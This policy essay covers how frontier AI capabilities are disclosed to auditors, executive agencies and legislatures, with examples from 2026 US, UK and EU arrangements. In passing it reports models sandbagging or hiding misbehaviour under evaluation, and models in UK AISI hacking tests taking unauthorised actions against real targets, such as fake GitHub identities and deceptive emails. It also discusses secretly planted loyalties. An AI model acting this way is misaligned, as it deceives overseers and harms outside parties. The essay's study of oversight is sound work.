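ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed, which also keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% under the Provider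 Adapter harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

ARC Prize treats the two results as measuring different things, which seems right. The standard-harness result is better for comparing companies. But someone worried about a secret advantage wants to know what the developer's own staff could get out of the model with whatever set-up worked best. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own launch coverage, confused the two by setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. If technology journalists make this mistake, a committee with one briefing paper and twenty minutes probably will too.

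#### Scores below a model's ability

OpenAI had already suspected that the standard harness limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but others can use the published settings to repeat the test, and ARC Prize's results for Astra also suggest that the harness affects scores.

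A model can score below its ability for other reasons too. Its safeguards may make it refuse dangerous tasks, so the test measures its refusals rather than its skill, which is why METR wanted a version without safeguards. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which testers call evaluation awareness, and hold back, or its makers may have trained it to hold back. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, but the model mostly did not hide the misbehaviour METR found. This somewhat reassured METR, which said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might just have learned to avoid detection.

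Testers can make underperformance harder to hide by trying many set-ups, and by training the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score rises more than a little practice would explain. Neither method is certain to work. If a model succeeds at a task without cheating, it has the ability, but it may fail a task it can do because nobody brought the ability out. A legislature should therefore ask for the best result anyone at the company has obtained and a description of how they obtained it.

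### What an auditor needs to see

Most legislators can't rerun a test, so they need someone to do it for them. Davidson and colleagues think it is especially important that independent auditors have enough access to confirm that the shared information is accurate and any redactions are appropriate. Officials without technical knowledge could then rely on the auditors to help them hold a developer to account.

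The level of access an auditor needs depends on the claim. To confirm a score, an auditor needs the exact model version the developer tested, without its usual restrictions, along with the harness and enough compute to repeat the attempts. METR had roughly this access for GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor can do this work remotely in a few weeks.

A claim that the company has no stronger system is much harder to confirm, because the auditor would have to find a system the company had not disclosed. This would require records of training runs and chip use. If the company had 100,000 chips and its declared runs accounted for 60,000, the auditor could ask what the other 40,000 were used for. The same records would help the auditor check claims about who uses the system and for what.

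Davidson and colleagues would ideally give auditors looking for secret loyalties the model, its training data and the training code, along with the code that generated the data, the full history of changes to that code, and other logs. Planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques, which someone reading the code would find much more easily than someone talking to the finished model. They would accept a fuller audit by an internal team and a limited one by outsiders if companies refuse to let outsiders see all this. That compromise gives weak protection against the person they worry about most, the chief executive, who is the internal team's boss.

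Readers can't judge a redacted passage, so an auditor has to compare the full document with the redacted one. Removing the name of a vulnerable program is reasonable, but the auditor should object if the developer has removed a statement that its monitoring failed on a third of the tests. The remaining text can be misleading even when each deletion is defensible, so the auditor also has to be free to say publicly when this happens.

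METR's contract to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol didn't guarantee that freedom. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR says that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it considered it an excellent step forward.

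### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside testers mostly ran a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and what staff do when it raises an alarm. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion because it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but METR had made much the same point about internal use in 2025.

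An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged to bring in such evaluators. Later that month several large AI companies signed an unenforceable accord at the White House, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the promises, but warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. It proposed that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to try to confirm or refute.

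Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says it uses evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

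Anthropic also says that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture is an odd fit for the independence requirement, since Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group, announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but its managers would still have reasons not to upset Anthropic. Nonprofits that use their own money avoid this problem, and Anthropic was discussing pilots with some, but there may not be enough of this funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and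 that it isn't clear who will pay them.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and staff. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so far, and will choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

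Apollo Research's publication terms are more precise than METR's were in June. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If it removes something, Apollo Research may explain how this affects its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so in its reports.

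Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised, because access to selected material is not the same as an employee's access. He concedes that it may satisfy the vaguer White House accord and hopes it will lead to more.

The agreements do little about secret advantages. OpenAI says that the first assessments concentrate on alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and on safeguards. Apollo Research will check whether a model could secretly work against OpenAI, but not whether somebody at OpenAI could secretly use a model against everyone else. Evaluators with access to unreleased models will at least know that those models exist. But METR can't rule out an undisclosed training run by examining one that it agreed on with the company.

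### When an employee has to speak up

If a developer lies to its auditors or never shows them the relevant system, its employees are the remaining source of information. Davidson and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a failsafe in case the other measures fail. They ask for secure reporting channels for employees and protection against retaliation.

An engineer might notice, for instance, that a large share of her company's chips is running a model that appears in none of its reports. She could tell her manager, who may be helping to hide the model, or a regulator, which could demand the records. Legal protection matters when she is deciding what to do. A law that lets her sue after being fired doesn't immediately restore her job, but it makes firing her more expensive and lets her know in advance which offices she can safely approach.

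California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at AI developers. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who ran the data centre might not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. That could be a serious gap, since Davidson and colleagues point out that some steps towards a coup, such as inserting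 secret loyalties into a model, may not be illegal.

Contact with outside evaluators has already led to a dispute of this sort. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to working with external assessors. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, it will make the evaluators' work harder, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

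If AI systems replace staff, there will be fewer potential whistleblowers, so Davidson and colleagues suggest that the systems themselves should alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Any such alert system would have to handle false alarms, because a novelist or a military historian might ask many of the same questions as a plotter.

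## Telling only the executive

Davidson and colleagues want executive officials to be one of several groups that learn about new capabilities. But since 2023, two US presidents have set up ways for developers to inform the federal government about their models, and each time the information went only to agencies under the president's control.

### The reporting duty of 2023

Joe Biden created a duty for companies to report on 30 October 2023, in the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called EO 14110. An executive order instructs the president's own officials, so Biden needed a law that let them make demands of companies. He told the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that allows presidents to direct industry for national defence.

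The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning large general-purpose models that are, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security. Companies had to describe any training they were doing or planning, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government wrote its own testing standards, the results had to cover whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Because planned training counted, the duty reached models that a company might never release. Companies could not exempt a model by adding safeguards before customers used it.

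Under Biden's provisional thresholds, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach the first threshold. Officials could therefore, in principle, compare a company's computing power with the training it declared to look for models it hadn't reported.

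The reporting section did not require the Commerce Department to pass anything to Congress or publish it. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalised it when Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the order in January 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Trump could end the duty without Congress's approval because Congress had never voted it into law.

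Some testing continued by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI had since 2024 let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Under Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still part of the Commerce Department. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

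### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed EO 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's staged release of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials. Most of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with strengthening the government's own cyber defences, while Section 3 covers developers.

The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (which it calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks. Homeland Security acts through CISA, the civilian agency that protects government networks and critical infrastructure. The three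 departments must consult the White House's cyber and science advisers and the Commerce Department about the design. The NSA's director then decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting several officials but without needing their agreement.

The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that companies could neither see nor contest the benchmark. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that he pointed out that a company can't refuse the label, even if it declines to hand over its model.

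The benchmark covers only hacking, one of the five capabilities that Davidson and colleagues single out, so a model could excel at the other four without crossing the threshold. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, described an even narrower scope, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He wrote that the framework was meant only for models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities".

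Section 3 also required the departments to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Government officials can therefore use the model itself as well as receive information about it, and may be the first outsiders to do so. The order calls for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and use, but leaves their content to the framework. The text does not limit the government to testing the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Sacks called the cut to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their launches.

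Developers can then work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so they can innovate and secure critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing them.

Trump ruled out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but this doesn't limit what officials may do under other laws.

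The order doesn't provide for any report to Congress, the courts or the public. It mentions Congress only indirectly, in the standard clause that makes everything subject to available funding. Under its closing provisions, it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. The only outsiders who might see an assessment are researchers with whom officials find it appropriate to share one.

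### What officials have done since June

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took them off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it didn't rest on any formal test or agreed threshold. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini,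 2026) reports that the government later worked with Anthropic on security and let the models return.

Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had done this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July, and it took place the next day.

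A Just Security analysis of the order predicted that judges would quickly block a permit system without a plausible basis in statute. However, officials used export-control law for Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to the request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order therefore created in practice the compulsory preapproval that its text rules out.

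The White House said in August that it had finished the framework on time but didn't publish it. The benchmark and thresholds are classified, but The Next Web points out that the framework itself isn't, so officials chose to withhold it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies receive the details and that it is unclear whether allied governments could be trusted partners.

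Outsiders know about the framework from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models (ones whose weights the developer keeps) that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who says that the framework defines neither condition clearly. Companies were reportedly to submit models as close to launch as possible. If so, the government might not learn about a model until the developer's staff had been using it for months.

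In September a coalition asked the administration to release the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that members of Congress need full access to it while they write their own rules for frontier AI. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

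### The British and European channels

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government ministry, is also an executive recipient, and developers give it access voluntarily. But it publishes much more, such as its detailed reports on Mythos Preview. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed something embarrassing about its own hacking tests. In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and that its researchers didn't fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets.

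An American legislator could therefore read more about these American models in a British agency's reports than in anything CAISI was publishing at the time. But no statute requires AISI to publish, so a British minister could tell it to stop, much as American officials reportedly told CAISI to do.

The EU has put its duties in a statute, the AI Act. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10^25 training operations, or after the developer learns that it will. That threshold is a tenth of Biden's. Developers of these models also have to test them and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice send the office a report on each model's risks, usually before release. These reports are broader than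 the American benchmark because they cover harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and hacking.

Most of this information stays with the Commission. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. The public gets a list of the models and, where it helps assess or reduce risks, a summary by the company. Still, the Commission can't abolish the Act's duties alone, because changing the Act requires the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission also has no army or intelligence service of its own, which makes it a less worrying recipient than the NSA.

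| Channel | What developers provide | Can they refuse? | What people outside the executive get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023–25 | Training plans, security of the weights, red-team results, size of large clusters | No | Nothing that the order required |
| Trump's order, from 2026 | Early access to models that are strong at hacking | Yes, on paper | Assessments for some researchers, "as appropriate" |
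| UK AI Security Institute | Early access for testing | Yes | Whatever test reports the institute decides to publish |
| EU AI Office | Notifications, incident reports and, from signatories of the code, risk reports | Only by not signing the code, which leaves the Act's duties in place | A list of models and some company summaries |

### Reasons to keep the circle small

The people in government who know most about hacking work for the executive. An NSA analyst can tell whether a model's attack is new or whether foreign intelligence services have used it for years, and may need classified information to do so. The analyst already has a security clearance and a secure room to work in. Most legislators have no staff who could do the same job.

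Executive agencies can also act on what they learn. If a model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, CISA can warn the hospitals and the software's maker can fix it before the model goes on sale. A legislature would probably need months to do anything comparable. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that opposes a licensing system, endorses a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers send models with materially new abilities to CAISI a few weeks before release. This would need no new law.

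Companies may be more honest with officials who can't repeat what they hear. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, calling for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between government and industry. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes sense, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well, or badly, on them.

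Telling fewer people should also reduce leaks, though the NSA's record on leaks is poor. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the agency, and a month later attackers used one of them in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals.

Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the cyber-insurance company Cowbell, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee frontier models alone. He suggested a body that developers would fund and regulators would back.

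These are good reasons to tell the executive first and to limit working attack methods to specialists. They don't justify withholding the framework from Congress, since it contains rules for companies and, as far as anyone has reported, no attack methods. They also don't justify withholding from a committee the fact that a model can take over small company networks, which AISI has said publicly about Mythos Preview.

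### The recipient is one of the offices feared

In the coup scenario described earlier, a president's office has the best hacking system and nobody outside knows about it. Under EO 14409, the NSA judges which models are best at hacking. The NSA is under the president's command and carries out hacking itself. The order may also give officials the first chance to use those models. There is no evidence that anyone set up the framework to seize power. But if a later president wanted to misuse it, the order wouldn't require anyone to tell the legislature or the courts that the capability existed.

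Within the executive, the Treasury, Homeland Security, the NSA and White House advisers all take part, and the Journal's sources described officials quarrelling over who should review models. The company also knows what it handed over. A president who wanted to keep a capability for himself would need all these people to cooperate or stay quiet. But he can dismiss agency heads, and companies have reasons not to anger him.

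According to leaked details in an Axios report that Nolan quotes, submitted models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with limited access for employees. This should make theft harder, and it might stop a chief executive from quietly using a model. But it could also make the problem worse, because officials might have freer use of the model than most of the people who built it, and fewer employees would be able to raise the alarm.

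#### Rewards and punishments

Critics of the order often cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which wouldn't let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms' ability to run cyber attacks* reports that the company objected to mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label bars defence contractors from using the company's products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and Anthropic has sued to overturn it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's part in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

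The label shows that the Pentagon was willing to hurt a frontier developer that refused its terms. It doesn't show that the government punishes companies for what they disclose, because the label predates the order and the dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic now has to rely on the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, to judge its models fairly against a benchmark that Anthropic may not see.

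The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and frequent opponent of the administration, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. But it objects that nobody can check whether they were. In its hypothetical examples, officials could secretly make one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The James Madison Institute, which starts from a very different political position, also expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

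Leverage can also make the information less reliable. After June 2026, a developer that finds a serious jailbreak has reason to fear that reporting it will take its product off the market, so it may test less thoroughly or describe the result vaguely. Any regulator with real powers creates some of this fear, but a published threshold at least lets a company predict the consequences of reporting honestly. A company that depends on officials for approval and contracts is also unlikely to tell a congressional committee unprompted that those officials are misusing its model.

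### The September Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds a reporting channel inside each company. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of safeguards that the companies promise in the one-page document: controls that monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. The internal team and the auditor report to the committee, and the Accord doesn't provide for them to report to the government, Congress or the public.

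They would mainly tell the directors whether the controls work, not everything a model can do or who has been using it. Still, it is useful to inform directors about a chief executive who keeps a capability to himself, because they can usually dismiss him. The arrangement is weaker at a company whose founder holds most of the votes and can replace the directors, and it does nothing about a president. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the companies signed voluntarily, and the text says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

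On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton, with leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new official name for AI. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days run from that date, they end on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, will build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

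The Force discussed no new laws or rules at that first meeting, but two days later Clayton said it was considering making incident reports mandatory. He cited Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Mandatory reporting would be the first federal reporting duty for frontier developers since Trump revoked Biden's. It would be narrower than Biden's because it would not cover models that had caused no incident. It would also give the Pentagon another source of information about Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk.

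## Telling the legislature

EO 14409 gives members of Congress no right to learn what the NSA finds out about a frontier model. But they could do more with the information than most officials because the president can't dismiss them.

### What legislators could do with it

Cutting off money is often the quickest thing a legislature can do. In late 2002 newspapers reported that Pentagon researchers were building Total Information Awareness, a system for searching personal records, such as travel and purchases, for signs of terrorism. In September 2003 Congress voted to stop funding it. The ban was a partial success, because some of the work continued under a classified part of the same budget, but the members who objected had known enough to write it.

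A law can bind companies as well as agencies, but it takes longer and the president can veto it. Committees can also summon witnesses and demand documents, though a reluctant official can delay this for years. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Donald Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021. Companies are in a weaker position to resist, since executive privilege (a president's claim to keep the advice he receives confidential) wouldn't cover a developer's test results.

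A legislature can remove the head of government as a last resort, which is one reason Davidson and colleagues want developers to tell several people from every major party. In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If everyone voted, they would still need 11 Republican senators to convict an impeached president. To override a veto, they would also need up to 31 Republican representatives. In December 2024, South Korea's opposition had 192 of 300 seats and needed 200 votes to impeach President Yoon. The motion got 204, so at least 12 members of his own party voted for it. People are more likely to turn against their own leader if they have seen the evidence themselves than if their opponents describe it to them.

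Telling only one party would also give that party a new secret advantage. A governing party that knew about a very good system for political strategy could use it at the next election. Davidson and colleagues propose making strategy systems widely available in normal cases. If that were too dangerous, they would give representatives of all political parties access to the systems, not just information about them.

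Telling several members of each party also helps if one of them is a close ally of the president or too busy to read the report. In a parliamentary system, where the government usually controls a majority, a committee without opposition members might hear only what ministers wanted it to hear. However, opponents of the government have a reason to exaggerate.

### Ways of telling a committee

A law can require a report on fixed subjects at fixed dates, which creates a record that legislators can compare from year to year. But a model that finished training the week after one report might be in use inside the company for months before the next.

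A closed briefing is an account given to selected legislators or officials, who must keep it confidential. It can happen within days, and speakers can say things they would not put in a public document. But the speakers choose what to include, and attendees may leave without any papers to check later.

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, because their election entitles them to classified information, though in practice agencies and committees decide who sees what. Their staff do need clearances. Cleared staff are important because members busy with committee work and campaigning won't read a 200-page test report.

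Under an automatic notice rule, someone must tell the committee whenever a particular event happens, so nobody can wait for a convenient moment. US law already requires this for some hacking. Since the defence act for fiscal 2018, the Pentagon has had to notify the armed services committees in writing within 48 hours of certain sensitive military cyber operations, or of using a cyber capability as a weapon. The notice comes after the event and doesn't cover a model that the NSA is only testing, but Congress could add a rule for that. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests that software should flag suspicious behaviour by the government's AI systems directly to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or the court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as suspicious, and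 it shouldn't be the office under supervision.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Nuclear weapons are probably the best American precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put them under a civilian commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to the same party. Section 15 required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about the commission's activities. The committee could subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts, and every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it. In 1954 Congress also required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed about its atomic work, and required all other agencies to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy.

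In late 1960 some members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found American nuclear bombs on allied countries' aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with one. The committee reported this to John F. Kennedy early in 1961, and in June 1962 he ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. This is close to what Davidson and colleagues hope disclosure would achieve. Legislators learned that a few people could use a weapon without permission, had an expert with them who understood the problem, and got a technical safeguard as a result.

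The committee also had serious faults. It did much of its work in private, so the rest of Congress largely had to take its word. Its members became some of the keenest supporters of nuclear power, and critics came to think they had neglected reactor safety. Congress abolished it in 1977.

### The intelligence committees and the briefings after 2001

In the mid-1970s a Senate investigation led by Frank Church uncovered illegal surveillance of Americans and plots to assassinate foreign leaders. Each chamber then created an intelligence committee. The National Security Act now requires the president to ensure that both committees are kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Congress took that phrase from the Atomic Energy Act.

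This duty has more gaps than the atomic one. Agencies may take account of the need to protect sensitive sources and methods. For covert actions, which are secret operations meant to influence events abroad, the president may in extraordinary circumstances tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee. A president can also ignore the duty. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and told the director of the CIA not to inform Congress, which found out that November after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

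After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept communications between people in the United States and people abroad without the warrants that a 1978 law required. Officials briefed the four leaders of the intelligence committees, and occasionally the party leaders, but most other committee members heard nothing. The exception that lets officials brief only eight members of Congress covers covert action, which this programme wasn't. A Congressional Research Service memorandum concluded in January 2006 that the restricted briefings appeared inconsistent with the law on informing Congress.

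Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended one of these briefings on 17 July 2003 and wrote by hand to the vice president, Dick Cheney, the same day. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, because he couldn't consult staff or lawyers, he couldn't fully evaluate the activities, much less endorse them. The briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms so he could later prove he had sent it.

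Two months later Congress cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, which its members could discuss openly. They couldn't openly discuss the NSA's programme until the New York Times revealed it in December 2005. Senate rules allowed the intelligence committee to object in public by voting to publish secret information, with the full Senate deciding if the president resisted. But most of the committee didn't know about the programme, so they couldn't use this procedure.

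Michael Hayden, who had directed the NSA, later told government inspectors that none of the members he briefed had suggested stopping the programme. Rockefeller had already said in writing that he couldn't judge it, so his failure to demand a halt is poor evidence that he approved. But telling the legislature doesn't guarantee that it will say no. Once Congress could debate the surveillance, it allowed much of it to continue under a 2008 law that gave a court a limited supervisory role.

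### Why the atomic committee was better informed

The comparison is a little unfair to the intelligence committees. The bomb's existence was public knowledge, and the atomic committee mostly wanted what the commission wanted, so officials had less reason to hide things from that committee. Still, several differences between the two arrangements would matter for AI.

The atomic commission had to inform all 18 members of the committee, who could argue among themselves about what they had heard. After 2001 the White House chose a handful of recipients and set the conditions. The atomic committee had experts who could tell it whether an official's answer made sense. It could also act on what it learned, because it handled the bills itself and, from the 1950s, the commission needed its authorisation to build new plants. Rockefeller sat on a committee with considerable powers, but he couldn't get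 it to use them without telling the other members what he had heard.

Congress has since corrected part of this. Under a 2010 amendment, a president who restricts a covert-action briefing must give reasons in writing, tell the rest of the committee that a restricted briefing took place, and provide a general description. The president must also reconsider the restriction within 180 days. A similar rule for AI would prevent the worst outcome, in which a committee doesn't know that it is missing anything.

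This would be harder with AI today for two reasons. First, private companies hold most of the information about AI, whereas in 1946 the commission controlled nearly everything atomic. Second, the president could remove atomic commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't protect the heads of expert agencies in this way. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that the decision ended an arrangement that had lasted ninety years. The president could therefore dismiss members of a new AI commission for telling Congress too much.

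A law could avoid both problems by requiring developers to report to a committee at the same time as they report to any agency. A company doesn't work for the president, although it may have good reason to avoid upsetting him, as Anthropic found in 2026.

### Bills in Congress, 2025–26

Most of the bills from these two years would send test results to an executive agency. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, comes closer than most to including Congress. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Members would therefore learn something about capabilities, but from a report by a member of the president's cabinet.

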